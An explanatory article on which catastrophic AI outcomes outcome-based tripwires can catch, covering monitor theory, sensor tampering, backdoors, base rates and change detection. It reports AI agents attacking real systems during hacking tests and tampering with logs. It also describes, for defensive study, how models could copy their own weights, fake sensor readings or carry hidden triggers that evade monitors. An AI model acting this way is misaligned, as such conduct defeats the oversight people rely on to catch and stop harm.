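# Which catastrophic AI outcomes can be caught by outcome-based tripwires

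## What is an outcome-based tripwire?

In AI safety, a tripwire is a mechanism that detects a defined danger sign and triggers a response, often a shutdown. An outcome-based tripwire responds to a bad result in the world, such as a stolen file or a failing power grid, regardless of what the AI system involved intended or how it reasoned.

A company that trains AI models could use an alarm on its network to protect its most valuable files, a model's weights. These are the learned numbers that make up the trained model, and they are all anyone needs, besides hardware and software, to run it. Suppose the weights fill 1,000 gigabytes, and ordinary work sends up to 20 gigabytes an hour out of the building. The company puts a meter on the outgoing link, with a switch that cuts the link once more than 50 gigabytes have left within an hour. If the weights start leaving at 500 gigabytes an hour, the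 switch cuts the link after about six minutes, when roughly a twentieth of the file has been copied. The switch works the same way whether a spy, an employee or the model itself is doing the copying.

AI companies use defences close to this one. In May 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed controls on outbound bandwidth among the measures that protect its weights from thieves without state backing. The company limited the traffic so that nobody could take all the weights, as Crouse reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (2025). Such a limit becomes a tripwire if reaching it triggers a response.

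### The parts of a tripwire

Every tripwire has five parts: a quantity watched, a sensor, a threshold, a decision and a response. The network alarm has all five in their simplest form. They are much harder to get right at the scale of a society, as the AI Kill Switch Act shows. Two members of the US Congress, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, proposed the bill in July 2026. According to Huxiu's *AI Kill Switch 法案* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, it would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow those systems, suspend access to them and shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these steps if, for instance, an AI caused at least ten deaths or more than $100 million in economic losses.

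The network alarm measures gigabytes per hour. The bad end-state, meaning the result its designers want to catch, is a complete copy of the weights on an outsider's server. The company has no monitoring on that server, so the designers picked a quantity that starts to change while the copy is still incomplete. Lieu and Moran instead picked the harm itself, measured in deaths and dollars.

The sensor is the device or procedure that takes the reading. A network meter is inexpensive and reads continuously, but hospitals, insurers and investigators have to count deaths and losses, which can take weeks. Somebody must then trace those deaths and losses to an AI system before they can be added to the totals in the bill.

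The threshold is the reading at which the alarm goes off. Raising it reduces false alarms, which are alarms set off by the system's authorised activity, but allows more damage before the tripwire triggers.

The next step is the decision, which can be automatic or made by a person. It is automatic in the network example, and heavy industry has long worked this way. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) points to the safety systems that halt refineries and chemical plants under hazardous conditions. The Kill Switch Act would leave the decision to a cabinet secretary, who would first consult other agencies. A person can filter out false alarms, but this takes time, and someone has to hold the power. Huxiu finds a problem with each candidate: a company has commercial reasons to wait, a government might use the switch against economic or geopolitical rivals, and a second AI may miss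 the same problems as the one it supervises. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) calls it "dangerously unclear" who would use the switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

The last part of a tripwire is the response, which is the action the alarm triggers. One of the simplest responses is to cut a network link. Shutting down an AI service takes at least three separate actions, according to Huxiu: stopping the model from generating plans, closing access to it, and blocking the commands it has already sent to other systems. Public discussion focuses on the first two, but the irreversible damage often comes from commands already under way, which switching off the model does not cancel. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as relatively straightforward for systems confined to data centres.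 For harder cases, the measures it lists include ways to stop an AI from spreading, and circuit breakers in stock markets, power grids and supply chains, which limit the damage even if the AI keeps running.

### From Bostrom to capability thresholds

The best-known early version of the idea is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which discusses how developers could control an AI far more intelligent than themselves. If the AI crossed a tripwire, its developers would shut the project down. Bostrom grouped tripwires with three other methods of limiting what such an AI can do: boxing (restricting its contact with the outside world), incentives, and stunting (for example, running it on slow hardware).

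John Danaher's 2014 summary of the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies describes Bostrom's three types of tripwire. Behavioural tripwires are detectors around a boxed AI that register any attempt to breach the box, such as by sending a radio signal. Ability tripwires test the AI regularly and shut it down if it gains a new skill or improves an old one too fast. Content tripwires monitor the AI's internal processing for suspicious changes, for instance in how it represents its final goals. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the same chapter, mentions a related device, the honeypot, which tempts a badly motivated AI into an action that reveals its motives.

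Bostrom thought tripwires were useful during development and in combination with other methods. But he worried that an advanced AI might subvert a tripwire in a way nobody had anticipated, and that developers might lose patience with tripwires that kept stopping their work and undo the safety gained. The reading-group guide adds that a tripwire only stalls a dangerous project, and a less careful group elsewhere may overtake the one that stopped.

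*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) turned the idea into an engineering problem. Its tripwires monitor a running AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human-level ability at most cognitive tasks) and shut it down if they detect an anomaly. The paper divides tripwires by what the designer has to know. A semantic tripwire responds to the contents of the system's thoughts or plans, such as a plan to deceive its developers. A technical tripwire responds only to features of the system's execution that do not depend on its algorithm, such as self-modification. Semantic tripwires require detailed knowledge of the system's algorithms and data structures. Since most of the relevant algorithms did not exist in 2017, the paper advised researchers to work on technical tripwires.

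They shared Bostrom's worry that developers might ignore or disable a tripwire that seemed to raise false alarms, "to disastrous effect". An outcome-based tripwire with a perfect sensor can still fail because somebody got tired of the alarms and disconnected it.

The word's meaning then changed. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) used it for the capability that triggers an "if-then commitment". In such a commitment, a developer promises to have specific protections in place if a model has that capability, and to delay the model if those protections are missing. He sketched six candidate tripwires, including the ability to guide a non-expert through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon, and the ability to automate AI research itself. A test result is enough to trigger such a tripwire, even if no harm has occurred.

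The older sense of "tripwire" is still used alongside the newer one. The Alignment Forum's *Tripwire* entry, last updated in the month Karnofsky's paper appeared, defines a tripwire as a mechanism that detects signs of misalignment (goals at odds with those the AI's developers intended) and shuts the AI down automatically. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) likewise describes tripwires as monitoring for dangerous "thoughts" or actions, then proposes an odd variant in which the AI wants to be shut down. The developers place the AI in a deliberately weak enclosure with the off switch just outside, so that it could break out and switch itself off if its abilities approached the dangerous level.

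### Three kinds of trigger

So "tripwire" covers rules that react to quite different things. The risk of a model copying its own weights to an outside server illustrates the differences.

- An **outcome-based tripwire** reacts to the result. The traffic alarm cuts the link when too much data leaves.
- A **process-based trigger** reacts to how the AI acts or reasons. A monitor reads the model's written reasoning and stops the run when a plan to copy the weights appears there.
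- A **capability threshold** reacts to what the model is able to do in tests, before any harm. The developer finds, in a closed test environment, that the model can carry out such a copy, and tightens security before releasing it.

Bostrom's content tripwires and the semantic tripwires of Babcock and colleagues are process-based. Bostrom's ability tripwires and all of Karnofsky's tripwires are capability thresholds. Outcome-based tripwires have no exact counterpart in this literature, although Bostrom's detectors around the box come close, since they detect events in the world, such as a radio signal leaving the box, rather than the AI's thinking. Laws can combine these kinds. For example, the Kill Switch Act covers deaths and losses, which are outcomes, but also an AI's attempts to hide from or evade the shutdown mechanism, which is a process-based criterion.

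Outcome-based tripwires appeal to designers because they require little knowledge of the AI. In particular, they need no theory of its motives, which may have nothing to do with the harm. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish autonomous misalignment from harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment, and note that misuse may begin with a system working exactly as intended. In that case, a monitor that looks for a treacherous plan in the model's reasoning would find none, while the traffic meter would give the same reading whether or not there was such a plan.

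An outcome-based tripwire also doesn't require access to the AI's reasoning, so a grid operator or a bank can run one without the developer's cooperation. Huxiu argues similarly for fixed limits on what an AI agent may do, such as a ceiling on any single payment, because someone only has to check whether the action stays within the limit, not judge whether the AI is out of control.

The drawback of outcome-based tripwires is that they trigger late. If officials wait for deaths and losses, Huxiu argues, the kill switch can respond to disasters but cannot prevent them; if they act on a mere anomaly, they may cut off essential services and cause losses of their own. Capability thresholds can trigger earlier, but they require inferring from laboratory tests what a model can do in the world, and slow improvement also makes them harder to use. Karnofsky concedes that a model may pass the hardest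 practical tests and still lack the capability that matters outside them.

### What counts as catastrophic

Karnofsky defines catastrophic threats as those with a nontrivial likelihood of causing more than $100 billion in total damage, or a substantial likelihood of causing more than $10 billion. For scale, he cites an estimate of $10 billion for the 2017 NotPetya ransomware attack, and trillions in lost output for the COVID-19 pandemic.

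The Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold is a thousandth of Karnofsky's upper figure of $100 billion. The lower threshold is sensible if damage builds up gradually, because people can react to the early harm. In Karnofsky's fraud example, early cases of AI-assisted fraud might lead banks to invest in better detection, which would reduce the danger before losses grew very large. But if the harm comes all at once, losses pass both figures at almost the same moment, so the lower threshold gives no extra warning.

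Some catastrophic outcomes can't be measured in dollars. Sienicki and Sienicki name human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent human disempowerment as three extreme endpoints. They define the last as a state in which humanity has permanently lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, along with any realistic way to restore it. It need not begin with an acute disaster, and people could be alive and prosperous throughout. In that case, a tripwire set to deaths or dollar losses would not trigger. Yet a permanent loss of human control is as much a catastrophe as a $100 billion disaster, so any account of what tripwires can catch has to cover both.

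### The three conditions

An outcome-based tripwire prevents a catastrophe only under three conditions.

1. **The bad end-state can be detected:** some available sensor registers it, or registers the process that is bringing it about.
2. **It can be distinguished from legitimate operation:** the reading differs from what authorised activity produces.
3. **It can be interrupted in time:** some response stops the harm before the point of no return, the moment after which no available response can prevent it.

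Computer scientists have an exact theory of what a monitor can enforce by watching a system run, which applies mainly to detection. The other conditions depend more on what normal activity looks like and on how fast people and machines can act. Sienicki and Sienicki touch on the same requirements when they ask whether people can recognise dangerous processes "and act while effective intervention remains possible".

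A tripwire works only if all three conditions hold. The network alarm worked because the copy went through the meter, 500 gigabytes an hour was far above the usual 20, and most of the file was still inside after six minutes. The alarm would have missed the copy if the weights had left by a route without a meter. If the company had sent a partner files of the same size every night, the reading could not have distinguished the copy from normal traffic. If the link had been fast enough to carry the whole file before the switch could act, the alarm would have been correct but too late to stop the copy.

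Designers sometimes cannot meet one condition without failing another. With a limit of 10 gigabytes, the switch would cut off the thief after little more than a minute. But ordinary work sends out up to 20 gigabytes an hour, so the switch would also cut off the company's staff on a normal working day, and someone would soon raise the limit again or unplug the meter.

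## When does a bad outcome leave a sign that a monitor can see?

The network alarm works because a thief can't copy the weights over the link without changing the meter reading. Many bad outcomes leave no such sign, sometimes because the sensor is missing, broken or fed false data. Other outcomes would not show up in time even in a complete and accurate record of events. Computer scientists have known fairly exactly which ones since 2000.

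### What a perfect monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) considers monitors that watch a program run step by step and halt it when its next step would break a rule. Firewalls and most access checks in operating systems work this way. Such a monitor can have a record of everything the program has done so far in this run, but it has no information about what the program will do later or what it would have done with other inputs.

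Schneider showed that a rule has to meet three requirements before a monitor like this can enforce it.

1. The rule must judge each run on its own. The monitor has only one run in front of it, so it can't apply a rule that compares several.
2. A forbidden beginning must stay forbidden however the run continues. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't let a violation pass in the hope that later steps will make up for it.
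3. Every forbidden run must break the rule at some definite step. Otherwise the monitor would wait forever without a reason to act.

Computer scientists call a rule that meets these requirements a safety property. Let G be the set of runs the rule allows. G is a safety property if every run outside G begins with a finite sequence of steps such that every run beginning with that sequence is also outside G. This means the rule forbids a recognisable bad event that nothing later can undo. "Safety" is a technical term here, and a safety property need not involve danger.

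Schneider's simplest example is the rule "no Send after FileRead". A program may read files and send messages, but it may not send anything after it has read a file. A monitor can enforce this with a two-state machine, which starts in "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program reads a file. In the "file read" state, the machine accepts every step except a Send. It has no permitted move for a Send, so the monitor halts the program. The table shows two runs that begin the same way.

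| Step | Accepted run | State afterwards | Rejected run | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send | no file read | Send | no file read |
| 2 | FileRead | file read | FileRead | file read |
| 3 | Add two numbers | file read | Add two numbers | file read |
| 4 | FileRead | file read | Send | program halted |

Schneider's monitor stores one fact about the past and does not need information about why the program tries to send a message. This makes it a good model for an outcome-based tripwire, except that the monitor blocks the forbidden step before it takes effect, while a tripwire that watches the world often gets its reading afterwards. The threshold of ten deaths in the AI Kill Switch Act is a safety property because nothing that happens later can lower the count, but officials will learn of the tenth death only after it has happened.

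The example also depends on how "Send" is defined. A computer has many ways to send a message, some of them deep in the system, and Schneider points out that the definition has to include them all. If it leaves one out, the monitor will miss messages sent that way, even if it enforces the rule exactly as written.

### Leaks and endless waits

Two ordinary security goals fail Schneider's test, and they fail it for different reasons.

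One goal is that no secret information should leak. Suppose a program holds a secret digit, 0 or 1, and posts a digit on a public page. One version always posts 1, and another posts the secret. If the secret happens to be 1, an observer of the page sees the same thing in both cases, yet only the second version has leaked anything. The versions differ only in what they would have posted if the secret had been 0, and that run never took place. The goal therefore fails the first requirement, because it concerns a whole set of possible runs. No monitor of a single run can enforce exactly "no leak", however good its sensors are.

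The other goal is that no user should be denied a service forever. Each run can be judged on its own, but a run that breaks this rule does not break it at any definite step. After a million steps of waiting, the program could still grant access at the next one. Permanent loss of human control has the same form, since no finite record can show that people will never regain it.

A deadline at least partly fixes the problem with the second goal. If the rule is that nobody may wait longer than some maximum time, every violation happens at a definite moment, so the rule becomes a safety property. But Schneider points out that if the limit is in seconds, the monitor can detect a violation without being able to prevent it, because halting the program doesn't stop the clock. If the limit is a number of program steps, halting the program does prevent a violation, since a halted program takes no more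 steps, but the user still doesn't get access.

### Replacing the outcome with a stricter rule

No deadline solves this problem for "no leak", but a monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule that is a safety property and also rules out the bad outcome. One such rule is "no Send after FileRead", since a program that never sends anything after reading a file can't send out what it has read. The rule also forbids harmless runs, such as reading a recipe and then sending a birthday greeting. The strictest possible rule forbids every run, which prevents all leaks but makes the computer useless. The 50-gigabyte limit on the network link is also a stricter rule, used in place of "nobody steals the weights".

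The size of this drawback depends on how finely the monitor can track data. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026), developed at Google DeepMind, applies a much finer version of Schneider's rule to coding agents, which are AI systems that write programs and run commands on a computer. In the paper's example, an agent may read a confidential inventory and upload status reports to an outside website. The agent first uploads a harmless report, and the monitor allows it. The agent then copies the inventory over the report. The monitor allows this too, because nothing has left the machine, but it marks the report as sensitive. When the agent repeats the upload with exactly the same command, the monitor blocks it. A monitor without memory would have to treat the two uploads alike.

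Tether still forbids more than actual leaks. It can't always trace which parts of a new file came from where, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first, even when it doesn't. Sistla and colleagues measured the effect of this on two collections of coding tasks, some of which included attacks. Among the runs within its scope, the monitor blocked all of the attacks, along with 2.3% of the harmless runs in one collection and 5.0% in the other.

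That is a small drawback, but the result doesn't cover runs that involve databases or background programs, which Tether can't follow in detail, although it can block all contact with them. It also doesn't cover attacks that do harm through the meaning of the content, without any forbidden flow of data. The result therefore supports stricter rules for outcomes that consist of data moving from one place to another, but it provides little evidence about outcomes such as persuasive lies or bad advice.

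Another way to get past Schneider's limit is to let the monitor do more than halt the system. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), proved that a monitor can enforce more than safety properties if it can also hold actions back and insert its own. For example, the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment isn't a safety property, since a missing confirmation might always arrive later. But a monitor could enforce it by holding each payment back until the confirmation appears, then releasing both.

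A monitor can't hold back every action until it knows whether the action is safe. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) discusses an example from Ligatti and colleagues in which a monitor can't see the reply to an email before deciding whether to let the email go out. The paper sorts actions by what the monitor can do about them, including those it can only observe.

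AI agents that send email and move money take many actions that nobody can reverse. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) develops the theory for these agents. If the monitor has to decide before each irreversible action, and must not interfere with runs that obey the rules, it can again enforce only safety properties. It can't enforce the payment rule, for example, because it can't recover the money after a payment, and blocking the payment may spoil a run in which the confirmation was about to come.

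Ray also separates rules by what it takes to check them. A daily cap on transfers can be checked with a clock and simple addition. A rule against emailing personal information to strangers is also a safety property, but checking it requires a person or program to judge whether a text contains personal information, and that judge will make mistakes. So an outcome can pass Schneider's test and still go undetected because the sensor isn't accurate enough.

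### When the reading stays normal

Schneider's result assumes that the monitor's input matches what the program does, and that the program can't interfere with the monitor. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is a report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make powerful AI systems do what their developers intend. It uses a thought experiment to show how badly a monitor can fail when its input is wrong.

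An AI runs a high-security vault with a diamond inside. It operates many devices, and the owner watches the room through a camera. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each plan it considers, and looks for a plan whose predicted picture people would approve of. Many of the plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. Some keep the diamond where it is. Others leave a fake on the pedestal, or alter the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after the real one is gone.

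The owner sees the same picture in each case, so a tripwire set to "no diamond on camera" wouldn't trigger, even though the diamond may be gone. The AI needn't be hostile for this to happen, because it selects plans by the picture they produce, and a plan that fakes the picture scores as well as one that protects the diamond.

Christiano and colleagues suggest asking the AI. If it can predict that an altered camera will show a diamond, it must contain the information that the camera has been altered. Developers could train it to answer questions about the room in simple cases, where people can check the answers, and hope that it also answers honestly in complicated ones. But the same training would reward an AI for learning to give whatever answer a person watching the camera would believe, because in the simple cases those answers are identical to the honest ones.

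No one made this worry precise for several years, and in the meantime researchers tried to measure how well the available methods worked. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built four collections of test cases at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In one of them, a short computer program represents the vault, and the owner gets three readings: the shine of the contents, their hardness, and a text description. Sometimes all three are normal because the diamond is there, and sometimes they are normal even though it is gone, for example because a rock of the same hardness has replaced it and other code has altered the shine and description readings. The task was to tell these cases apart without being given the right answer for any of the difficult ones.

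The researchers trained language models to predict the readings, then searched the models' internal activity for a signal that distinguished genuine cases from faked ones. One of their methods learned from cases where the readings disagreed, on the theory that disagreement is a sign of tampering that only partly worked.

In the vault cases, four methods beat the simple baselines. In another collection, made up of stories, an AI has a profit target and an auditor checks the bank's website, phones the bank and goes through the transactions. The method based on disagreement did best there but was far from perfect. In a collection of computer programs with test results, no method made much progress. These results are old. The models were small even for 2023, and the researchers wrote the faked cases themselves instead of letting an AI find its own.

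*Telling FIBS* (2026) later reported that probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, are effective at detecting sabotage and can catch deception that the model never puts into words. But *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the worry about training. It proved that if developers give feedback only on an AI's behaviour, no training method can guarantee honest answers about things the developers can't observe, even when all the feedback is correct. If the feedback contains mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, a fully capable AI will reproduce the evaluator's beliefs, including the mistakes.

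The two results are compatible because Friedl and colleagues rule out a guarantee for methods that use only behaviour, while probes use the model's internals. But a tripwire that relies on probes needs access to those internals, which outcome-based tripwires were supposed to work without.

### What more sensors add

Installing several sensors can compensate for the unreliability of each, but their number matters less than whether they can all fail for the same reason. Suppose that each of three sensors misses a bad outcome one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three will miss it only one time in a thousand. But if a single cause, such as a power cut or an intruder in the system that collects the readings, also disables all three one time in twenty, they will miss about one outcome in twenty. A fourth sensor with the same weakness would hardly change that.

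With independent sensors, a tripwire can also react to disagreement between them, not just to a bad reading. Friedl and colleagues describe a weather station whose wind gauge has jammed and always shows "no wind". That reading isn't suspicious by itself, since many days are calm, but observations from a second station would expose the fault on the first windy day. However, sensors also disagree for harmless reasons, and each such mismatch is a false alarm.

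Disagreement between sensors only helps if whoever tampers with them leaves at least one alone. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the vault report, describes a toy world where this condition fails. Two cameras measure the colour of whatever is in front of them, and a plate under the diamond measures the weight on it. Although the cameras and the plate work on different principles, a robot can fake all three readings by pushing objects of the right colour in front of the cameras and a rock of the right weight onto the plate. The readings then agree wherever the diamond is.

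One answer is to keep a sensor secret by leaving its readings out of everything the AI plans with, as *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, a response to the vault report, proposes. An AI that is only trying to produce good readings on the other sensors has no reason to fake this one, and won't if faking it takes any effort. This is a good argument as long as the AI is the only source of tampering and doesn't care about the hidden sensor. As the same piece points out, the argument doesn't cover a thief from outside, who wants to fool the owner and may try to screen every sensor in the room.

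Christiano and colleagues recommend many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them. They think a sufficiently capable AI might defeat any fixed set of sensors, even one that includes a human inspector who visits the vault, because the AI could stop the inspector from reporting and write the report itself. They also think people should avoid having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system. This was speculation in 2021, but by July 2026 AI agents were already trying to tamper with logs.

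The ARC follow-up suggests checking whether the readings are normal for the usual reason. The camera usually shows an unchanged diamond because light keeps reflecting off the same undisturbed object. If a thief swaps in a perfect copy between two frames, the picture stays the same but this explanation no longer holds, so a monitor that could test it would raise the alarm. When ARC proposed this, it had no adequate definition of an "explanation" and thought there was a good chance that finding the explanations would be impossible.

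### Damage that waits

A problem can leave no sign even when every sensor is working and nobody has tampered with anything. Hidden flaws in software are the standard case. Roger and colleagues give the example of a function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first one. It passes tests that 1 plus 1 is 2 and that 2 plus 2 is 4, because the error appears only when the two numbers are different.

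An attacker can also arrange this on purpose. In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026), researchers gave an AI system a hidden instruction that took effect only when a user's message contained a trigger. On the ordinary tests, which never contained the trigger, the altered system made exactly the same decisions as the clean one, and both gave harmful outputs in 13.3% of cases. On 58 tests that did contain the trigger, 81.0% of the altered system's outputs were harmful, including leaked secrets and decisions that broke the system's own policies. Running more of the ordinary tests would not have exposed the hidden instruction, and using a better judge of the outputs did not, because the two systems don't differ on those tests.

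Under Schneider's distinctions, the flaw's existence is a fact about future runs, so a monitor can't detect it from the current run. A monitor with the right sensor can detect the harm when it happens, because the harm is a definite step in a particular run. ARC likewise expects it to be "radically easier" to recognise a hidden trigger when somebody uses it than to find it in an idle model.

An outcome-based tripwire therefore cannot trigger until the flaw becomes active, so its value depends on how much damage the first activation does. If a faulty function spoils one sum in a spreadsheet, someone can correct the sum and fix the function. But if the same flaw is in the control software of every power station in a country, or in a new AI model that an older one helped to build, the first visible sign may be every copy failing on the same day.

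## When can the sign be told apart from legitimate operation?

A sensor can accurately detect a bad outcome and still be useless for a tripwire, because authorised work produces the same reading. Sometimes the readings overlap completely, and further monitoring cannot distinguish the bad outcome from authorised work. More often they overlap partially, and telling them apart takes time and causes false alarms.

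### Two runs with the same record

Engineers worked out the theory of complete overlap in the 1990s, while looking for broken parts in heating systems. The parts were hard to reach and had few sensors around them, so technicians had to infer faults from limited data. In 1995, Meera Sampath and colleagues published the key definition, which calls a hidden fault diagnosable if an observer can detect every occurrence of it with certainty within a bounded number of events (Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis, 2018, *On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems*).

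Suppose a valve in a heating system can stick shut. The observer has a record of the controller's commands and of a meter that shows whether hot water is flowing, but can't inspect the valve. The table shows two possible runs.

| Day | Command | Meter | Valve in run A | Valve in run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open | flow | working | working |
| 2 | close | no flow | working | working |
| 3 | stay closed | no flow | working | sticks shut |
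| 4 and every later day | stay closed | no flow | working | stuck |

The observer has only the commands and meter readings, which are the same in both runs. If the controller may leave the valve closed forever, no analysis of the record can reveal the fault, so it isn't diagnosable.

Now suppose the sensors stay the same, but normal operation requires the controller to open the valve at least once every 30 days. Water then flows in run A but not in run B. As long as nothing else can block the water, an open command without flow occurs only in runs with the fault, so the observer learns of the fault within 30 days.

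According to *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms* (Cassez, 2010), a fault is undiagnosable exactly when, for every waiting time, some run that has continued for at least that long after the fault leaves the same record as some fault-free run.

In one of Cassez's examples, a system emits two signals, and a fault may occur between them. In one version, the gap between the signals is at most 3 time units in every run without a fault and longer than 3 in every run with one, so a clock is enough to detect the fault. In another version, a faulty run can also have a gap of 2.7, which is possible without a fault too. The fault is then undiagnosable, even though a clock would still detect it whenever the gap is longer than 3.

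Engineers can check for such pairs by running two copies of a model of the system together and searching for a faulty run and a fault-free run that leave the same record. According to Lafortune and colleagues, the time this takes grows only polynomially with the size of the model. But the model has to include everything the system can do, including all its authorised behaviour. An engineer can write such a model for a boiler, but nobody has one for an AI agent that writes and runs programs. A tripwire's designer can still apply the test by hand and try to describe an authorised run that would leave the same record as the bad one.

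Harmful actions by AI agents are often easy to tell apart from legitimate ones, but not always. AI companies test their models' hacking skills by asking them to break into practice machines, and in several such tests Claude models attacked real systems instead. Anthropic later found that one of its monitors, which checks each action before it takes effect, would have blocked only 7% of the actions in one of these attacks. The company suggests that this attack looked unusually like a regular exercise, and the monitor had instructions to let exercises through.

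Anthropic's classifiers for cyberattacks flagged more than 40% of the steps in each of the three attacks the company tested, including many steps from before the models reached the internet. They would have stopped all three attacks, but Anthropic doesn't use them in hacking tests because they flag so much of the authorised work.

These monitors checked whether an action looked like an attack, but a legitimate test differed from a real attack in who owned the target machine. Designers can make the two easier to tell apart by narrowing what counts as legitimate. After the incidents, Anthropic asked outside testers to run hacking tests without internet access by default, except for a connection to the model (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). If no authorised run contacts an outside machine, any such contact is a clear sign of trouble, like an open command without flow in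 the heating system. Like other stricter rules, this one forbids some harmless work, so it can't apply to an agent whose job is to browse the web.

### Rare outcomes and common flags

When the overlap is partial, a reading can be more likely in a bad run than in a harmless one and still almost always come from a harmless run. This happens when the bad outcome is rare among all the runs the tripwire monitors.

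Anthropic had this problem in 2026, when it searched about 481 million transcripts (records of what its models had done) for cases like the attacks on real systems. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four incidents that the company already knew about, which comprised seven runs, and no others as severe. Roughly one in 1.3 million flagged transcripts therefore came from one of these incidents.

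A short formula gives the share of flags that are real:

share of real flags = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of all runs that are bad, s is the share of bad runs that the scan flags, and f is the share of harmless runs it flags. In Anthropic's search, p was about one in 69 million and f was about one in 52. Even if the scan caught every bad run (s = 1), only about one flag in 1.3 million would be real. For half of the flags to be real, the scan would have to flag only about one in 69 million harmless runs.

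If a company had tied an automatic shutdown to this first scan, it would have stopped 9.2 million runs to catch seven. This could still be worthwhile if the response is cheap and the harm is very large. If a needless stop ends a single task that someone can restart, and so costs one dollar, the company pays about $1.3 million for each real case, which is little compared with the cost of a catastrophe. But if each alarm shuts down a whole service at a cost of $100,000, the company pays about $130 billion per real case, which is more than Karnofsky's $100 billion threshold for a catastrophic threat.

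The ratio of one in 1.3 million is rough. Anthropic intended the first scan to flag broadly rather than to serve as an alarm, and the flagged transcripts may include milder problems. The search may also have missed cases, as an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts did. But even if the flagged transcripts contained another thousand cases, only about one flag in 9,000 would be a real case.

Companies deal with low base rates by checking in stages. They run a quick scan of everything, then a more thorough check of whatever it flags. This can reduce the alarms to a number people can handle. According to rud.is (2026), a technical blog that analysed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, a second-stage filter on the company's internal monitoring leaves about 50 cases a week for researchers to read. That number is low partly because the monitors check only a sample of some kinds of traffic,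 in places 0.2% or less.

OpenAI has reported similar volumes. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade publication, reports that the company monitored tens of millions of runs by its coding agents over five months and got about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or around seven a day. Many came from deliberate tests, and no real run triggered the highest level. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately, which is some evidence that it misses few cases, although employees can only report what they notice.

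Both systems review runs after they end. The later stages make an alarm more reliable, but each one also takes time in which a tripwire could have acted.

### How long a small change takes to show

Weak evidence can add up over many readings. The statistical theory of this is called sequential change detection. Its best-known method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Xie, Zou and colleagues survey the results in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021).

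CUSUM gives each new reading x a score, which is the logarithm of how much more likely the reading is after the bad change than before it. The procedure adds the scores to a running sum W and resets the sum to zero whenever it would become negative:

W(today) = max(0, W(yesterday) + ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x)))

Here f₀ describes normal readings and f₁ those after the change. The alarm goes off when W reaches a threshold b. The scores are negative on average before the change, so W stays near zero, and positive on average afterward, so W climbs.

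Suppose the daily readings follow a normal distribution, and let x be a reading measured in standard deviations (SD) from the usual average. If the bad process raises the average by d SD, the reading's score is dx − d²/2. For a shift of one SD, the score is x − 0.5. In the table, the shift happens after day 4.

| Day | Reading | Score | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.2 | −1.7 | 0 |
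| 3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 2.1 |

The evidence for a shift comes from the sum of these readings, since none is remarkable alone. Even without a shift, a reading of 1.9 or more occurs about one day in 35.

The expected delay follows from how fast the sum climbs. Let D be the average score of a reading after the change. D measures how far the bad data differ from normal data, and statisticians call it the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To keep false alarms about γ days apart, the designer sets the threshold at roughly ln γ. Since the sum climbs by D a day, it reaches the threshold after about

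delay ≈ ln(γ) / D

days. In 1971 Gary Lorden proved that, as false alarms become very rare, no other procedure can have a shorter worst-case delay than this, and that Page's procedure achieves it. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, describes this as the first theory of its kind.

For a shift of d standard deviations in normally distributed data, D is d²/2. If the designer accepts one false alarm per 10,000 days, ln γ is 9.21. A shift of one standard deviation then takes about 18 days to detect, and a shift of 0.1 takes about 1,840 days, or five years.

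The formula is exact only in the limit, and it overstates the delay for small shifts. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) notes that the time between false alarms at a threshold of b is e^b days only up to a constant factor. When the shift is small, the sum moves in small steps and rarely climbs far by chance, so the designer can use a lower threshold. A finer approximation, which treats the sum as moving continuously, gives (e^b − b − 1)/D for the time between false alarms and (b − 1 + e^(−b))/D for the delay. The table compares the two approximations.

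| Shift | D | Simple formula | Finer approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 SD | 2 | 4.6 days | 4.5 days |
| 1 SD | 0.5 | 18 days | 15 days |
| 0.5 SD | 0.125 | 74 days | 49 days |
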